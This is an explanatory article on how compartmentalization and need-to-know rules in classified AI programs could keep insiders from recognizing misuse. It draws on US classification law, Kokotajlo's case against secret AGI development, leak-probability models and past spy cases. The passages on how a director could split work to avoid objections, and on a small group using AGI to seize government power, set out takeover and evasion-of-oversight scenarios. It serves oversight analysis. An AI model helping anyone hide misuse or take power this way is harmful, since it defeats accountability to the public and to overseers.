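# Compartmentalization and Whether Insiders Can Recognize Misuse of AI

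## What do compartmentalization and need-to-know mean in a classified AI program?

Compartmentalization divides a secret program into parts so that a security clearance alone does not give anyone access to all of them. It relies on the need-to-know rule, under which a cleared person receives a secret only if an assigned task requires it. Intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories have long worked this way to limit how much a spy or a careless employee can reveal.

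The same division may also make misuse easier. Misuse here means the use of a program, by people with authority over it, for unlawful ends or to gain illegitimate power. It usually takes the work of many insiders, including officials, contractors and the staff of supplier companies. Knowing participants help and understand the purpose, while unknowing participants do work that serves the misuse but cannot see what it is for. Before insiders can object, they need recognition, which means seeing enough of the facts to conclude correctly that misuse is taking place. If compartments keep most of the staff from recognizing misuse, someone who wants to abuse a classified AI program may need fewer willing helpers than its size suggests. How far this is true depends first on what the rules let each person see, and the United States publishes its rules in some detail.

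### Levels, clearance and the need-to-know decision

The basic text on classification is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which replaced an order from 1995. No later president appears to have replaced it as of December 2026. It sets three levels according to the harm that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official who classifies information must be able to identify or describe that damage, and when in significant doubt must choose the lower level or not classify at all.

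A document's classification level indicates how much harm its disclosure could cause, but doesn't settle who may read it. To read it, a person must meet three conditions: an agency head or a delegate has found them eligible (this is the clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need-to-know. A Top Secret clearance therefore makes someone eligible for access to Top Secret documents but does not by itself entitle them to read any particular one.

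The order defines need-to-know as a determination "within the executive branch" that someone requires specific information for a "lawful and authorized governmental function". On paper, then, nobody can need a secret for an unlawful task. The order does not name the official who makes the determination, but in practice the decision usually falls to whoever holds the document or manages the program. A staff member who suspects that something is wrong in a neighboring compartment would therefore usually have to ask the people running that work for access, and checking whether it is legal is not normally an assigned task.

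Section 1.7 of the Obama administration's order bars officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. Ronald Reagan's 1982 order on classification contained nearly the same words. Officials who violate section 1.7 knowingly, willfully or negligently face sanctions ranging from a reprimand to removal. Anyone with authorized access who believes in good faith that a classification is improper may challenge it, and agencies must offer an impartial review, an appeal to an interagency panel and protection from retribution.

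The ban is weaker than it looks. Only people who already have access can bring a challenge, and a compartment keeps their number small. They can challenge whether information should be secret, not whether the activity is lawful. The ban also depends on an official's motive for classifying information, and an official with a bad motive can often point to a good one. For example, if an agency used a genuine intelligence method on an unlawful target, a description of the abuse would still reveal the method, so officials could cite the need to protect it. No one can sue to enforce the order, because its terms create no right against the government.

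### Compartments, special access programs and Congress

Some classified information is protected more tightly than its classification level requires. Sensitive compartmented information is intelligence about sources, methods or analysis that agencies handle in separate control systems under the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence agencies. Signals intelligence is one such system. Staff may normally read this information only in specially secured rooms. A special access program is any classified program with stricter access limits than its classification level normally requires. That definition also covers intelligence compartments, but the term usually refers to military programs, such as a new aircraft or a sensitive operation.

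People enter a compartment one at a time. A manager nominates someone who has the right clearance and a reason to take part, and an official with authority over access approves the nomination. The newcomer is "read in" when a security officer briefs them on what the program covers and what to keep from colleagues, and they sign a further nondisclosure agreement. When the job ends, an officer reads them out, but they must still keep the program's secrets. Two engineers with identical clearances may sit at neighboring desks and work on the same project, yet be unable to discuss their work because they are read into different compartments.

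Only the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General, the secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and their principal deputies may create a special access program, unless the president authorizes someone else. The Obama administration instructed them to keep the number of programs to "an absolute minimum" and the number of people in each "reasonably small". Agency heads may also restrict access by the Information Security Oversight Office, the unit of the National Archives that supervises the whole classification system. They may admit only the office's director and one other employee to a given program, or the director alone if the program is extraordinarily sensitive.

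The Defense Department sorts its special access programs by how much it discloses about them. It confirms that an acknowledged program exists but keeps the details secret. It keeps even the existence of an unacknowledged program secret. A waived program is an unacknowledged program for which the Secretary of Defense has also restricted reporting to Congress.

Section 119 of Title 10 of the US Code governs those reports. By March 1 each year, the Secretary must give the defense committees a report on special access programs. Under the text current in August 2026, the report includes the total budget request and, for each program, a brief description, its milestones and its cost so far. The waiver clause lets the Secretary leave out information, case by case, after finding that including it would harm national security. The Secretary must then give that information, and the reason for withholding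 it, to the chair and the ranking minority member of each committee. The statute defines the defense committees as the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees of both houses and their defense subcommittees. If that means the four full committees and the two appropriations subcommittees on defense, at most twelve of the 535 members of Congress receive the details of a waived program.

A separate law, 50 U.S.C. 3093, governs covert action, meaning operations meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must approve each one in a written finding. A finding may not authorize any action that would violate the Constitution or any statute, and no covert action may be intended to influence politics, public opinion or the media inside the United States. The congressional intelligence committees normally learn of each finding, but in extraordinary circumstances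 the president may tell only eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight.

| Kind of activity | Who in Congress receives the details | When |
|---|---|---|
| Special access program, acknowledged or unacknowledged | The defense committees | 30 days before the start, then yearly |
| Waived special access program | Chair and ranking minority member of each defense committee | Alongside the reports that omit the details |
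| Covert action | The House and Senate intelligence committees | Before the start, as a rule |
| Covert action with limited notice | The leaders of both parties in each house, and the chair and ranking minority member of each intelligence committee | Before the start, as a rule |

Other secret programs follow variants of these rules. A parallel section of Title 50 allows the Administrator of the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons to waive even the 30-day wait. The Defense Department also runs programs under "alternative compensatory control measures", a lighter form of restricted access. Those programs have a similar notice period, but the Secretary may start one early to avoid exceptionally grave harm and tell the committees within ten days.

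All of this lets more people know that a program exists and what its managers say it is for, but it reveals much less about what the program does from day to day. Members of Congress mostly learn what the executive branch tells them, and someone misusing the program from inside would help prepare that account.

### Hiding the method, the purpose or the existence

Compartments in a secret program can hide different things, and what they hide affects whether insiders can recognize misuse. Suppose an engineer adapts an AI model to sort intercepted messages. If the compartment hides only the techniques that make the model work, people elsewhere in the agency still know that it sorts messages and could notice if the agency used it on the wrong people. A compartment can also hide the task's purpose. The engineer then gets sample data and an accuracy target but never learns whose messages the finished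 system will read, and so may unknowingly contribute to a use they would have objected to.

A compartment can also hide that the program exists. Outsiders who might have asked questions, including courts, reporters and most of Congress, then don't know there is anything to ask about. But a program's secrecy toward outsiders is a poor guide to how widely knowledge is shared inside it. Everyone in an unacknowledged program might understand its purpose, while nearly everyone working on an acknowledged one might not.

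A program's purpose is often visible only when facts are combined. For security reasons, the Obama administration's order lets officials classify a collection of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an association that no single item does. A foreign analyst or an employee who assembled such items might learn what a program is for, and a rule that stops the analyst from assembling them tends to stop the employee too.

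Compartmentalization limits what each person knows. It is easily confused with separation of duties, which requires several people for an action so that no one can carry it out alone. A bank applies separation of duties when it requires two signatures on a large transfer. An AI developer would apply it by requiring two people to approve any copying of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies them has the model. A program can have either practice without the other. Two officers who must both turn a key to fire a weapon may each know everything about it. In a heavily compartmented program, one director may be able to order anything while no subordinate sees more than a fragment of the work. The two practices can also conflict, because a second signature guards against misuse only if the signer knows enough to refuse.

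States apply the idea unevenly to nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the US president has sole authority to decide on a launch, while some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to decide. Carrying out an American launch order still takes several people, but they have no say in whether to give it. Gibbons sees a similar concentration in AI, where the head of one company can decide to release a model that others may later use to do great harm.

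### What "a classified AI program" refers to in late 2026

The phrase "classified AI program" can describe either current practice or a proposal. Currently, government agencies run commercial models on classified networks. Microsoft put an OpenAI model on an isolated Top Secret cloud in 2024, and Anthropic announced models for agencies working in classified environments in 2025. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and directed agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). It also revised the policies for governing and overseeing such systems (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*).

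In this arrangement, how the model is made is mostly not a government secret. A company trains it in its own data centers, with staff who need no clearance, and a version then goes onto a network where the questions, the answers and the purpose are classified. The compartment covers how the model is used, so the people who know the model best may know the least about what it does on that network.

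The other meaning is a government-led AGI project, a state program to build AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. In such a project, development would be secret too, and the researchers themselves would work inside compartments. The best-known official call for one came in 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, a reference to the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Its concrete proposals were for government contracts and funding for private companies, so it may have had in mind something less centralized than the phrase "Manhattan Project" suggests. That same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that some form of government AGI project would arrive by 2027 or 2028,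 arguing that no start-up could handle superintelligence.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examined how safeguards such as formal dissent channels and a board with binding authority could make a US project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether there should be one. She also described how one might begin. The government might use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilizing industry, to compel companies to accept contracts and to steer the supply of computing hardware. Rivals could not train frontier models without the hardware, so the effect might resemble nationalization even though no company had changed ownership. Lawyers dispute whether the Act extends that far without Congress or the courts. Some on the American left, including Ackerman (2026) in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, advocate outright public ownership.

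No government has announced a project of this kind, and none is publicly known to exist in the United States as of December 2026. This doesn't rule out a secret program, but a hidden American project seems unlikely because frontier AI requires enormous data centers and many of the world's few hundred or few thousand leading researchers, both of which would be hard to hide.

Gibbons notes that US Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. His department's Genesis Mission, which began that November, has drawn the same comparison, but it applies AI to scientific research and is far from a secret effort to build AGI. The Chinese technology outlet Huxiu reported in *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) that the department chose its first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials, and that universities lead 168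 of them.

The Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal AI policy and reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It does not build AI either. President Trump announced the task force on October 4, 2026, after signing an order on September 29 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Its four leaders are Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. When Trump named them, the force had no statutory authority or budget, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

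The Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the members commissioned a study of AI risks and discussed no new laws or rules. One of the force's tasks is to build a system through which AI companies report breaches and other incidents to the government. Clayton, who chairs the force, is also one of the six officials who can create a special access program, but he holds that power as Director of National Intelligence.

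## Why would divided knowledge reduce the number of people a misuser must win over?

An official who can create a special access program has a large say in who enters it, but can't do its work alone. Suppose the director of a secret program with 500 staff wants to spy on the president's political opponents with an AI model that sorts intercepted messages. The director needs engineers to adapt the model, other staff to connect it to the messages, analysts to read what it flags, contractors to keep the computers running, and lawyers to approve the paperwork. If all these people understood the purpose, some might refuse. The director can usually replace someone who refuses, but that person may also go to an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), a member of Congress or a reporter, and one report could end the scheme.

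Compartments let the director use people's work without winning them over. The engineers work from sample messages, the staff who connect the data see account numbers without names, and the analysts get flagged messages under a heading such as "suspected foreign contacts". Each task would look much the same in a lawful program, so people who would have known about the misuse in an open program take part without knowing, and the director doesn't have to persuade, bribe or threaten them.

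A few people still have to know, including whoever picks the targets and whoever uses the results. The director can choose them for loyalty, and the normal access procedure makes this easy. If a skeptical colleague asks why they were left out, the director can answer "you have no need-to-know" without explaining further. The director may not have to set up the compartments, because most secret programs already have them.

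Dividing the work helps the director only if the job can be split into parts that look innocent. An analyst who can't judge a message without knowing who wrote it will soon learn too much. The argument also assumes that the staff would object if they understood. If most of them approved of spying on the president's opponents, the director could tell them. Dividing the work also makes the director's job harder, because people who don't know what a system is for tend to build it badly, and someone with a wider view has to correct their mistakes.

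### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes a version of this argument about AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, its author and a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, predicts that whoever builds AGI will keep it secret for some months. When he wrote, he guessed that the public typically learned of a new frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen that delay because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition from rivals and an order to stop.

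Within the company, only leadership, security staff and a few teams in a silo would know what the newest systems could do. Kokotajlo expected companies to tighten these silos as they improved their security. He also expected AGI to do much of the research, so the project would involve fewer people than Google's projects to build a censored search engine for China (Dragonfly) and analyze drone video for the Pentagon (Maven). Google employees protested against both in 2018 after learning what they were for. In a secret AGI project, a few dozen people would have the job of finding out whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously.

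Kokotajlo includes government officials because he thinks the company's leaders would want the president on their side, even if they cared only about their own power. If they told the president nothing and an employee blew the whistle, the White House might become alarmed and shut the project down. If they had already told him that the technology was dangerous and powerful, that China must not get it, and that they needed his help with security, he would be part of the secret, and his first thought about the same employee would be "Traitor!" The White House could then help prevent leaks and discredit anyone who talked. Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the government could stop the project without the president's approval. The president couldn't evaluate the technical case for safety himself, and he would hesitate to bring in outside experts because each of them might leak.

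Silos reduce the number of people who can object, while a president who is already in on the secret makes each objection less likely to succeed. An employee who recognizes the misuse, accepts the personal risk and reports it through the proper channel could still reach someone who considers the report, rather than the misuse, to be the offense.

Kokotajlo's main fear is that the small group, in a hurry and with little outside criticism, might wrongly conclude that a superhuman AI had the goals they meant to give it. Even if they got the goals right, they could use the AI to take over the US government and later the world. He also describes a milder temptation, in which they worry about being tried for reckless decisions they made along the way and ask the AI how to avoid a trial.

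He once favored secrecy because he thought that openness would intensify the race and that the best protection was for good people to build AGI first. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that even good people would be tempted to abuse such power. He also expects the Chinese government to find out anyway, much as Soviet spies learned about the Manhattan Project while most of Congress did not. He would still keep the model weights secret. But he wants companies to publish their best internal test results and safety arguments, to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models the companies use internally, and to let employees criticize the safety arguments in public without asking permission. He is less sure of these proposals than of his view of the problem.

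Readers on the forum LessWrong raised several objections to Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. One argued that so much openness would speed up other American companies by showing them which research to pursue, and asked how Kokotajlo would deal with misuse. Another doubted that the secrets would matter much, since outsiders can already guess which problems remain to be solved before AGI. A third objection, the most relevant to misuse, was that whoever sets the AI's goals ends up with the power, and that person will be a developer or the president whether or not the public knows. On this view, wide knowledge wouldn't help once a few people had an AI that could act for them without anyone else's labor. It could still help before then, while they depended on employees, suppliers and officials who could refuse.

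### How many people would object?

The more people recognize the misuse, the more likely it is that at least one will object. Suppose that *k* people recognize it and that each objects with probability *q*, independently of the others. All of them stay silent with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*, so at least one objects with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

Suppose *q* is 2%, so 49 out of 50 people who recognize the misuse say nothing. If 500 people recognize it, the chance that at least one objects is still over 99.9%. With 20 people it is 33%, and with 5 it is 10%. For a group of 36, roughly Kokotajlo's "few dozen", it is 52%.

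But colleagues don't decide independently. They have the same boss, hear the same legal justification and see what happens to anyone who complains. Suppose that in half of all programs the pressure is so strong that nobody would ever object, while in the other half each person has a 4% chance of objecting. The average is still 2%, but a group of 500 now produces an objection only half the time. The result for a group of five hardly changes. The simple formula therefore overstates how reliably large groups produce an objection.

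Objections can also fail. If only one in ten succeeds, 500 informed people still stop the misuse 63% of the time, but 20 people stop it only 4% of the time. The 63% is too high if all the objections reach the same complicit president, because then they fail together.

| People who recognize the misuse | Chance of an objection, 2% each | Chance of an objection, 4% each in half of programs and 0% in the rest | Chance of a successful objection, if one in ten succeeds |
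|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | over 99.9% | 50% | 63% |
| 20 | 33% | 28% | 4% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 1% |

The value of *q* probably also depends on *k*. A director who needs only five knowing participants can pick the five least likely to object. If each of them has a 0.5% chance of objecting, the chance of any objection is about 2.5%. In a large group, however, each member may leave it to someone else to speak up. That effect would cancel the advantage of numbers only if it made each of 500 informed people about a hundred times less likely to object than each member of a group of five.

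### How many people would recognize the misuse?

The number of people who recognize the misuse, taken as given so far, depends on how the program divides its facts among its staff. Suppose ten facts point to the misuse and a person needs any four of them to recognize it. One fact might be that the messages come from inside the country, and another that the results go to a political adviser. If each of the 500 staff has a 50% chance of seeing each fact, 83% of them, or about 414 people, see at least four. If the chance is 10%, only 1.3% of them do, or about six people.

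The director has cut what each person sees to a fifth, but the number who recognize the misuse has fallen by a factor of about 65, because recognition requires several facts at once. The share of people who have all of those facts falls much faster than the share who have any given one. If each person who recognizes the misuse has a 2% chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection drops from nearly 100% to about 12%.

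Conversation between staff reverses much of this effect. If two people each have a 0.1 chance of seeing any given fact, the chance that at least one of them has seen it is 0.19. When they pool what they know, the chance that they have four facts between them is about 10%, compared with 1.3% for either one alone. For five people, it is 64%. If all 500 staff talked in pairs, about 52 of them would recognize the misuse instead of six. A rule against discussing work with colleagues therefore makes staff much less likely to recognize misuse, even if its only purpose is to stop leaks.

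These figures assume that facts reach people at random, but real compartments work differently. Suppose there are five compartments, each with 100 people and a different two of the ten facts. Nobody sees four facts, whereas about 60 of the 500 people would have seen at least four if the facts had spread at random and each person had still seen a fifth of them on average. People in the same compartment can't learn any new facts from each other. But any two people from different compartments have four facts between them and would recognize the misuse once they shared what they knew. Anyone with access to two compartments would also recognize it.

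Staff also have unequal access to information. Suppose 490 staff members each see any given fact with a probability of 0.1, while ten system administrators and auditors each see it with a probability of 0.5. On average, about eight of those ten recognize the misuse, compared with about six of the other 490. Someone trying to hide the misuse would therefore care much more about who held those ten jobs than about the rest of the staff.

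Facts also differ in importance. A list of targets might be enough to show whether a program is misusing AI, even when nine technical details are not. People can also act without being certain. Someone who knows two facts may become suspicious and look for more. Some of those suspicions will be wrong, since a few facts about a lawful program can also look strange. Managers therefore have an honest reason to dismiss questions, and a dishonest manager can give the same reason.

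### What past leaks can and can't tell us

Some data exist on how long real secrets last. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) modeled whether thousands of people could have hidden something like a faked moon landing. He assumed that each of *N* people who know a secret has the same small probability *p* of leaking it in any year, by accident or on purpose, and that a single leak exposes it. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the same formula as for objections. He used this as the yearly rate of exposure, which makes the probability of exposure within *t* years 1 − e^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)).

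Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals that insiders had exposed. The National Security Agency (NSA) collected internet users' data through a program called PRISM; the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama; and the FBI's forensic laboratory used unsound methods that sent innocent people to prison. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out, and worked backward from that to *p*.

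| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated minimum chance of a leak per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Using the lowest estimate, Grimes calculated that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with at most a 5% chance of exposure, and about 1,250 could do so for ten years. With the FBI estimate, the same formula gives a five-year limit of about 42 people.

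The estimates differ by a factor of 60, and the way Grimes counted people may explain much of the difference. The 30,000 are the entire staff of the NSA, most of whom probably knew nothing about PRISM. The 6,700 are the recent officer corps of the whole Public Health Service, and the 500 are the FBI's modern forensic staff. Grimes deliberately chose large numbers because they make each person seem less likely to reveal a secret, which favors the conspiracy believers he wanted to refute. He acknowledged that only people who know enough about a deception should be counted.

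That number matters most for compartments. The PRISM data fit 30,000 people who almost never talk as well as they fit 300 people who talk a hundred times as often. If Grimes had counted only the FBI's 28 dedicated hair analysts, his formula would have given about 0.4% per person per year, or 2.6% over six years. That happens to be close to the invented 2% above, though one case can't establish a rate. Grimes thought that lasting secrets probably depend more on involving few people than on those people being unusually discreet.

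*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) criticizes Grimes's study in detail. Hagen thinks people should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence rather than dismiss it because "someone would have talked". He points out that Grimes could sample only secrets that came out, which makes people look more talkative than they are. Grimes's large headcounts push the estimate the other way, and nobody knows which error is bigger. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted the Tuskegee study only from the late 1940s, when penicillin was available, although the doctors had deceived the men since 1932. Using all 40 years would lower the Tuskegee estimate by a bit more than a third, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how many people knew.

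Hagen's other objections are more relevant here. One is that leaks often fail to expose anything. Before Edward Snowden released documents about NSA surveillance in 2013, a technician at the phone company AT&T and two NSA employees had already raised the alarm, with little effect. Snowden had proof, which people in narrow compartments may have trouble getting because they see so few documents. Hagen also takes up the philosopher M R. X. Dentith's point that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. They came across it while working for the institutions concerned. Dentith adds that many people who do take part may not know it.

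The mathematics has problems too. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed an error in the equations for groups whose size changes over time, but didn't change the results for groups of constant size. The formula still never allows an average of more than one leak a year, so a secret shared by everyone on Earth would take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Grimes's *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), which uses the corrected formula, treats the process as "memoryless", meaning that earlier events don't affect the chance of a leak. But a failed complaint may frighten the next person into silence or teach them to bring documents.

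Even critics of the model mostly accept that larger conspiracies are more likely to come out, other things being equal. Hagen makes this point, and so does Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math*, which otherwise rejects the model. But Hagen adds that other things are often not equal, including compartmentalization. The data therefore give some support to the idea that fewer informed people means fewer leaks, but they can't be used to estimate how large the effect is.

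### How the knowing participants might organize themselves

The few people who do understand the misuse could still betray one another. The economists Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008) modeled this problem in *How to Organize Crime*. In their model, each member of a criminal organization holds incriminating information about himself, such as his identity or whereabouts. Giving it to another member makes him more dependable, because that member can then punish him for not cooperating. But if the police catch the member he told, they catch him as well.

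The best arrangement depends on how members' risks of getting caught compare. When the risks are similar, members should either share nothing or form pairs in which each person can incriminate only the other. When the risks differ a lot, the members in most danger should confide in a hub of one or two people whom the police are least likely to catch.

An earlier draft, Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006), gives an example with four members. The organization gains 1 from making a member dependable and loses 2 when a member is caught. Members A and B each have a 25% chance of getting caught, and C and D each have a higher chance, β. A and B should confide in each other, since doing so adds an expected loss of 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 0.375 for each of them, which is less than the benefit of 1. If C then confides in this pair, the police can reach C through either of them, and the chance that they catch at least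 one is 7/16, or about 44%. If C confides in D instead, the chance that the police catch D is β. So C and D should confide in each other if β is below 44%, and in A and B if it is above.

The result changes if the police find members by watching for crimes. The best structure in the example is then a hub who holds everyone's secrets but cannot be caught, because the hub commits no crimes. The organization gains 3 from this arrangement, compared with 0.5 from two pairs. A director who gives only spoken instructions and never touches the system would be in a similar position.

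Everyone in Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model knows that the organization is criminal, and members hide from each other only what could incriminate them, so the model doesn't explain how a program keeps most of its staff ignorant of its purpose. It does suggest that the people who know the purpose need not be especially loyal by temperament, because compromising information can hold them together, and that secrets will end up with the person investigators are least likely to examine. In a classified program, that may be a senior official whom auditors have no authority to question.

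### Specialization can hide problems without any secrecy rules

Insiders can fail to recognize a serious problem even when nobody is hiding it. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets, and a presidential commission found that managers had withheld information from their superiors. In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) describes how she started from the same assumption but gave it up after working through NASA's records. She found that the managers had followed the rules and that people throughout the agency knew that earlier flights had damaged the O-rings, so she attributed the accident to mistake rather than misconduct.

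Engineers had analyzed the damage after each flight and judged the risk acceptable, and each safe return seemed to confirm it. Senior officials relied on those judgments. At the lowest level of review, engineers argued for whole days over thick packets of charts, but by the top level the review had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes and left out the doubts and contradictory data. Outside safety inspectors came rarely and heard about a problem only if the engineers had called it serious. In *System Effects*, Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that an organization's structure and its members' dependence on one another for information obscure how serious a problem is from the people responsible for oversight. She found the same pattern in the loss of the shuttle Columbia 17 years later.

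The division of labor also affected the people who investigated the disaster. The commission had three months, so it relied on staff investigators to conduct 160 interviews and recommend witnesses. Of the fifteen working engineers who had joined a conference call the night before the launch, the commission heard only the seven who had opposed launching. The call's participants had been at three sites, and nobody brought them together afterward. Until they read Vaughan's draft years later, they knew only what had happened at their own site and what others had said on the call.

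Compartments may add less than the drop from 414 people to six suggests, because large organizations have many unknowing participants even without secrecy rules. In the example with ten facts, anyone who saw four recognized the misuse, but at NASA nearly everyone had the central fact and still misjudged what it meant. A misuser could also rely on ordinary specialization and on a reassuring explanation that staff repeat to one another until it seems normal.

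A doubtful engineer at NASA could ask colleagues about the O-rings, and the formal review before each launch was open to all. In a compartmented program, asking the same question could be a security violation. Specialization makes it hard to see the whole program, and compartment rules also forbid people from trying. However, Vaughan's cases concern errors of judgment about a machine, and people may be quicker to notice that their agency is spying on a politician than that a rubber seal is wearing out.

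### Where objections should come from

If the argument is right, staff who know what a secret program is for should sometimes protest or resign, while staff with narrow technical tasks should mostly carry on and express surprise when they learn its purpose. Silence from the second group would then be weak evidence that a program is lawful, because they would have been just as silent if it had an unlawful purpose they couldn't see.

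People who work across compartments, such as system administrators, auditors, lawyers and employees who transfer between projects, are the most likely to expose misuse. Otherwise, it is likely to be exposed by outsiders, including victims, reporters, courts or Congress. Someone planning misuse would have reason to keep insiders who cross compartments away, so an unexplained cut in auditors' access should worry overseers more than a general tightening of secrecy.

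The argument would be weaker if evidence showed that people in narrow compartments often guess the purpose anyway, from rumors, the kind of experts their employer hires or the equipment it buys. It would also be weaker if fully informed people stayed silent nearly as often as uninformed people, because fear or loyalty would then protect a misuser better than ignorance does. Exposed programs can help settle both points, although the record will be missing the secrets that compartments hid most successfully.

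## What does compartmentalization protect?

Managers usually divide a secret program so that an employee who turns out to be a spy, a thief or careless can't give away the parts they never saw.

Suppose a program has 500 staff in five compartments of 100, and each person has a 0.2% chance of being a spy. The chance that the program employs at least one spy is 63%. If all staff can see the whole secret, that is also the chance that a foreign government learns it. If the compartments are sealed, each has an 18% chance of containing a spy, and the government learns the whole secret only if it has a spy in every one, which has a chance of about 1 in 5,000. An employee who needs several facts to recognize misuse faces much the same obstacle as a rival who needs every part of a design.

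Foreign intelligence services, though, look for recruits with wide access rather than choosing people at random. Some secrets, such as a list of informants, also do all their damage if a single document leaks.

### The atomic spies

The Manhattan Project's sites followed different rules, which allows a rough comparison. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, kept most workers to their own tasks. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, scientists talked more freely and could attend a weekly colloquium on one another's work.

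Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, spied for the Soviet Union in New York and then at Los Alamos. In New York, from December 1943, he worked on one method of enriching uranium and handed over reports on it. He later told British investigators that he grasped the size of the American program and the importance of plutonium only after he moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. By June 1945 he had given his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, copied its design.

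Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist at Los Alamos, separately told Soviet intelligence about implosion, the technique of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates. This let Soviet scientists check one account against another. In 1951 the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs and three other spies, not including Hall, had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months.

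Fuchs gave away far more from Los Alamos, the open site, than from the compartmentalized one, but the sites differed in more than their rules. Los Alamos held the most valuable secret and would have attracted spies under any rules. Fuchs's job there included calculations on implosion, so a strict need-to-know rule would have reduced what he passed on but still left him with much of the most important information. David Greenglass, an Army machinist in a Los Alamos workshop, had a smaller job and could supply only rough sketches of the explosive charges.

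Secrets also leaked from the divided sites. George Koval, an agent of Soviet military intelligence, served in the US Army at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and then at Dayton, Ohio. Compartmentalization did little to stop him because his job, checking radiation levels, took him through buildings that most workers never entered. He reported on the production of polonium, a material in the bomb's trigger.

### Hanssen, Snowden and Teixeira

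Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, sold secrets to Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. In 1985 he named three Soviet intelligence officers who were secretly helping the United States, and the Soviet Union executed two of them. Hanssen had worked on Soviet operations, so he had good reason to know such names, and stricter limits on access would probably not have protected the officers.

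Compartmentalization could have protected much else. A commission led by William Webster, a former FBI director, reported in 2002 that Hanssen had browsed the bureau's case database and searched it for signs that the FBI suspected him. He told the commission that any clerk could have found sensitive material there. The database logged searches, but nobody reviewed the log closely enough to notice his.

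Edward Snowden administered computer systems as an NSA contractor in Hawaii. In 2016 the House intelligence committee said that he had taken about 1.5 million documents and that most had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. Narrower access would have kept him from taking most of the documents. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025) reports that the NSA responded by requiring two authorized people to sign off on high-risk tasks, watching staff for unusual behavior and running independent audits. These measures restrict what a person can do alone without requiring anyone to know less about the agency's work.

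Tighter access would also have kept Snowden from proving that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorized the bulk collection. The same limit would have blocked both the documents that exposed the program and those that only helped foreign governments.

Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects in an online chat group until his arrest in April 2023. He maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit and did not need the reports he read for his work. The Air Force's inspector general found that colleagues had caught him looking at intelligence unrelated to his job and that some supervisors failed to report it fully. Enforcing the existing need-to-know rule would probably have stopped him without any new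 compartments. The inspector general also criticized the unit for giving weekly intelligence briefings to support staff so that they would understand why their work mattered.

Snowden and Teixeira both maintained computer systems for other people, which gave them far more access than their rank suggested. In August 2013 Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, said he planned to replace about 90% of the agency's system administrators with automation. Such a cut removes potential leakers, but it also removes the people best placed to recognize misuse.

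### Weights and algorithmic secrets

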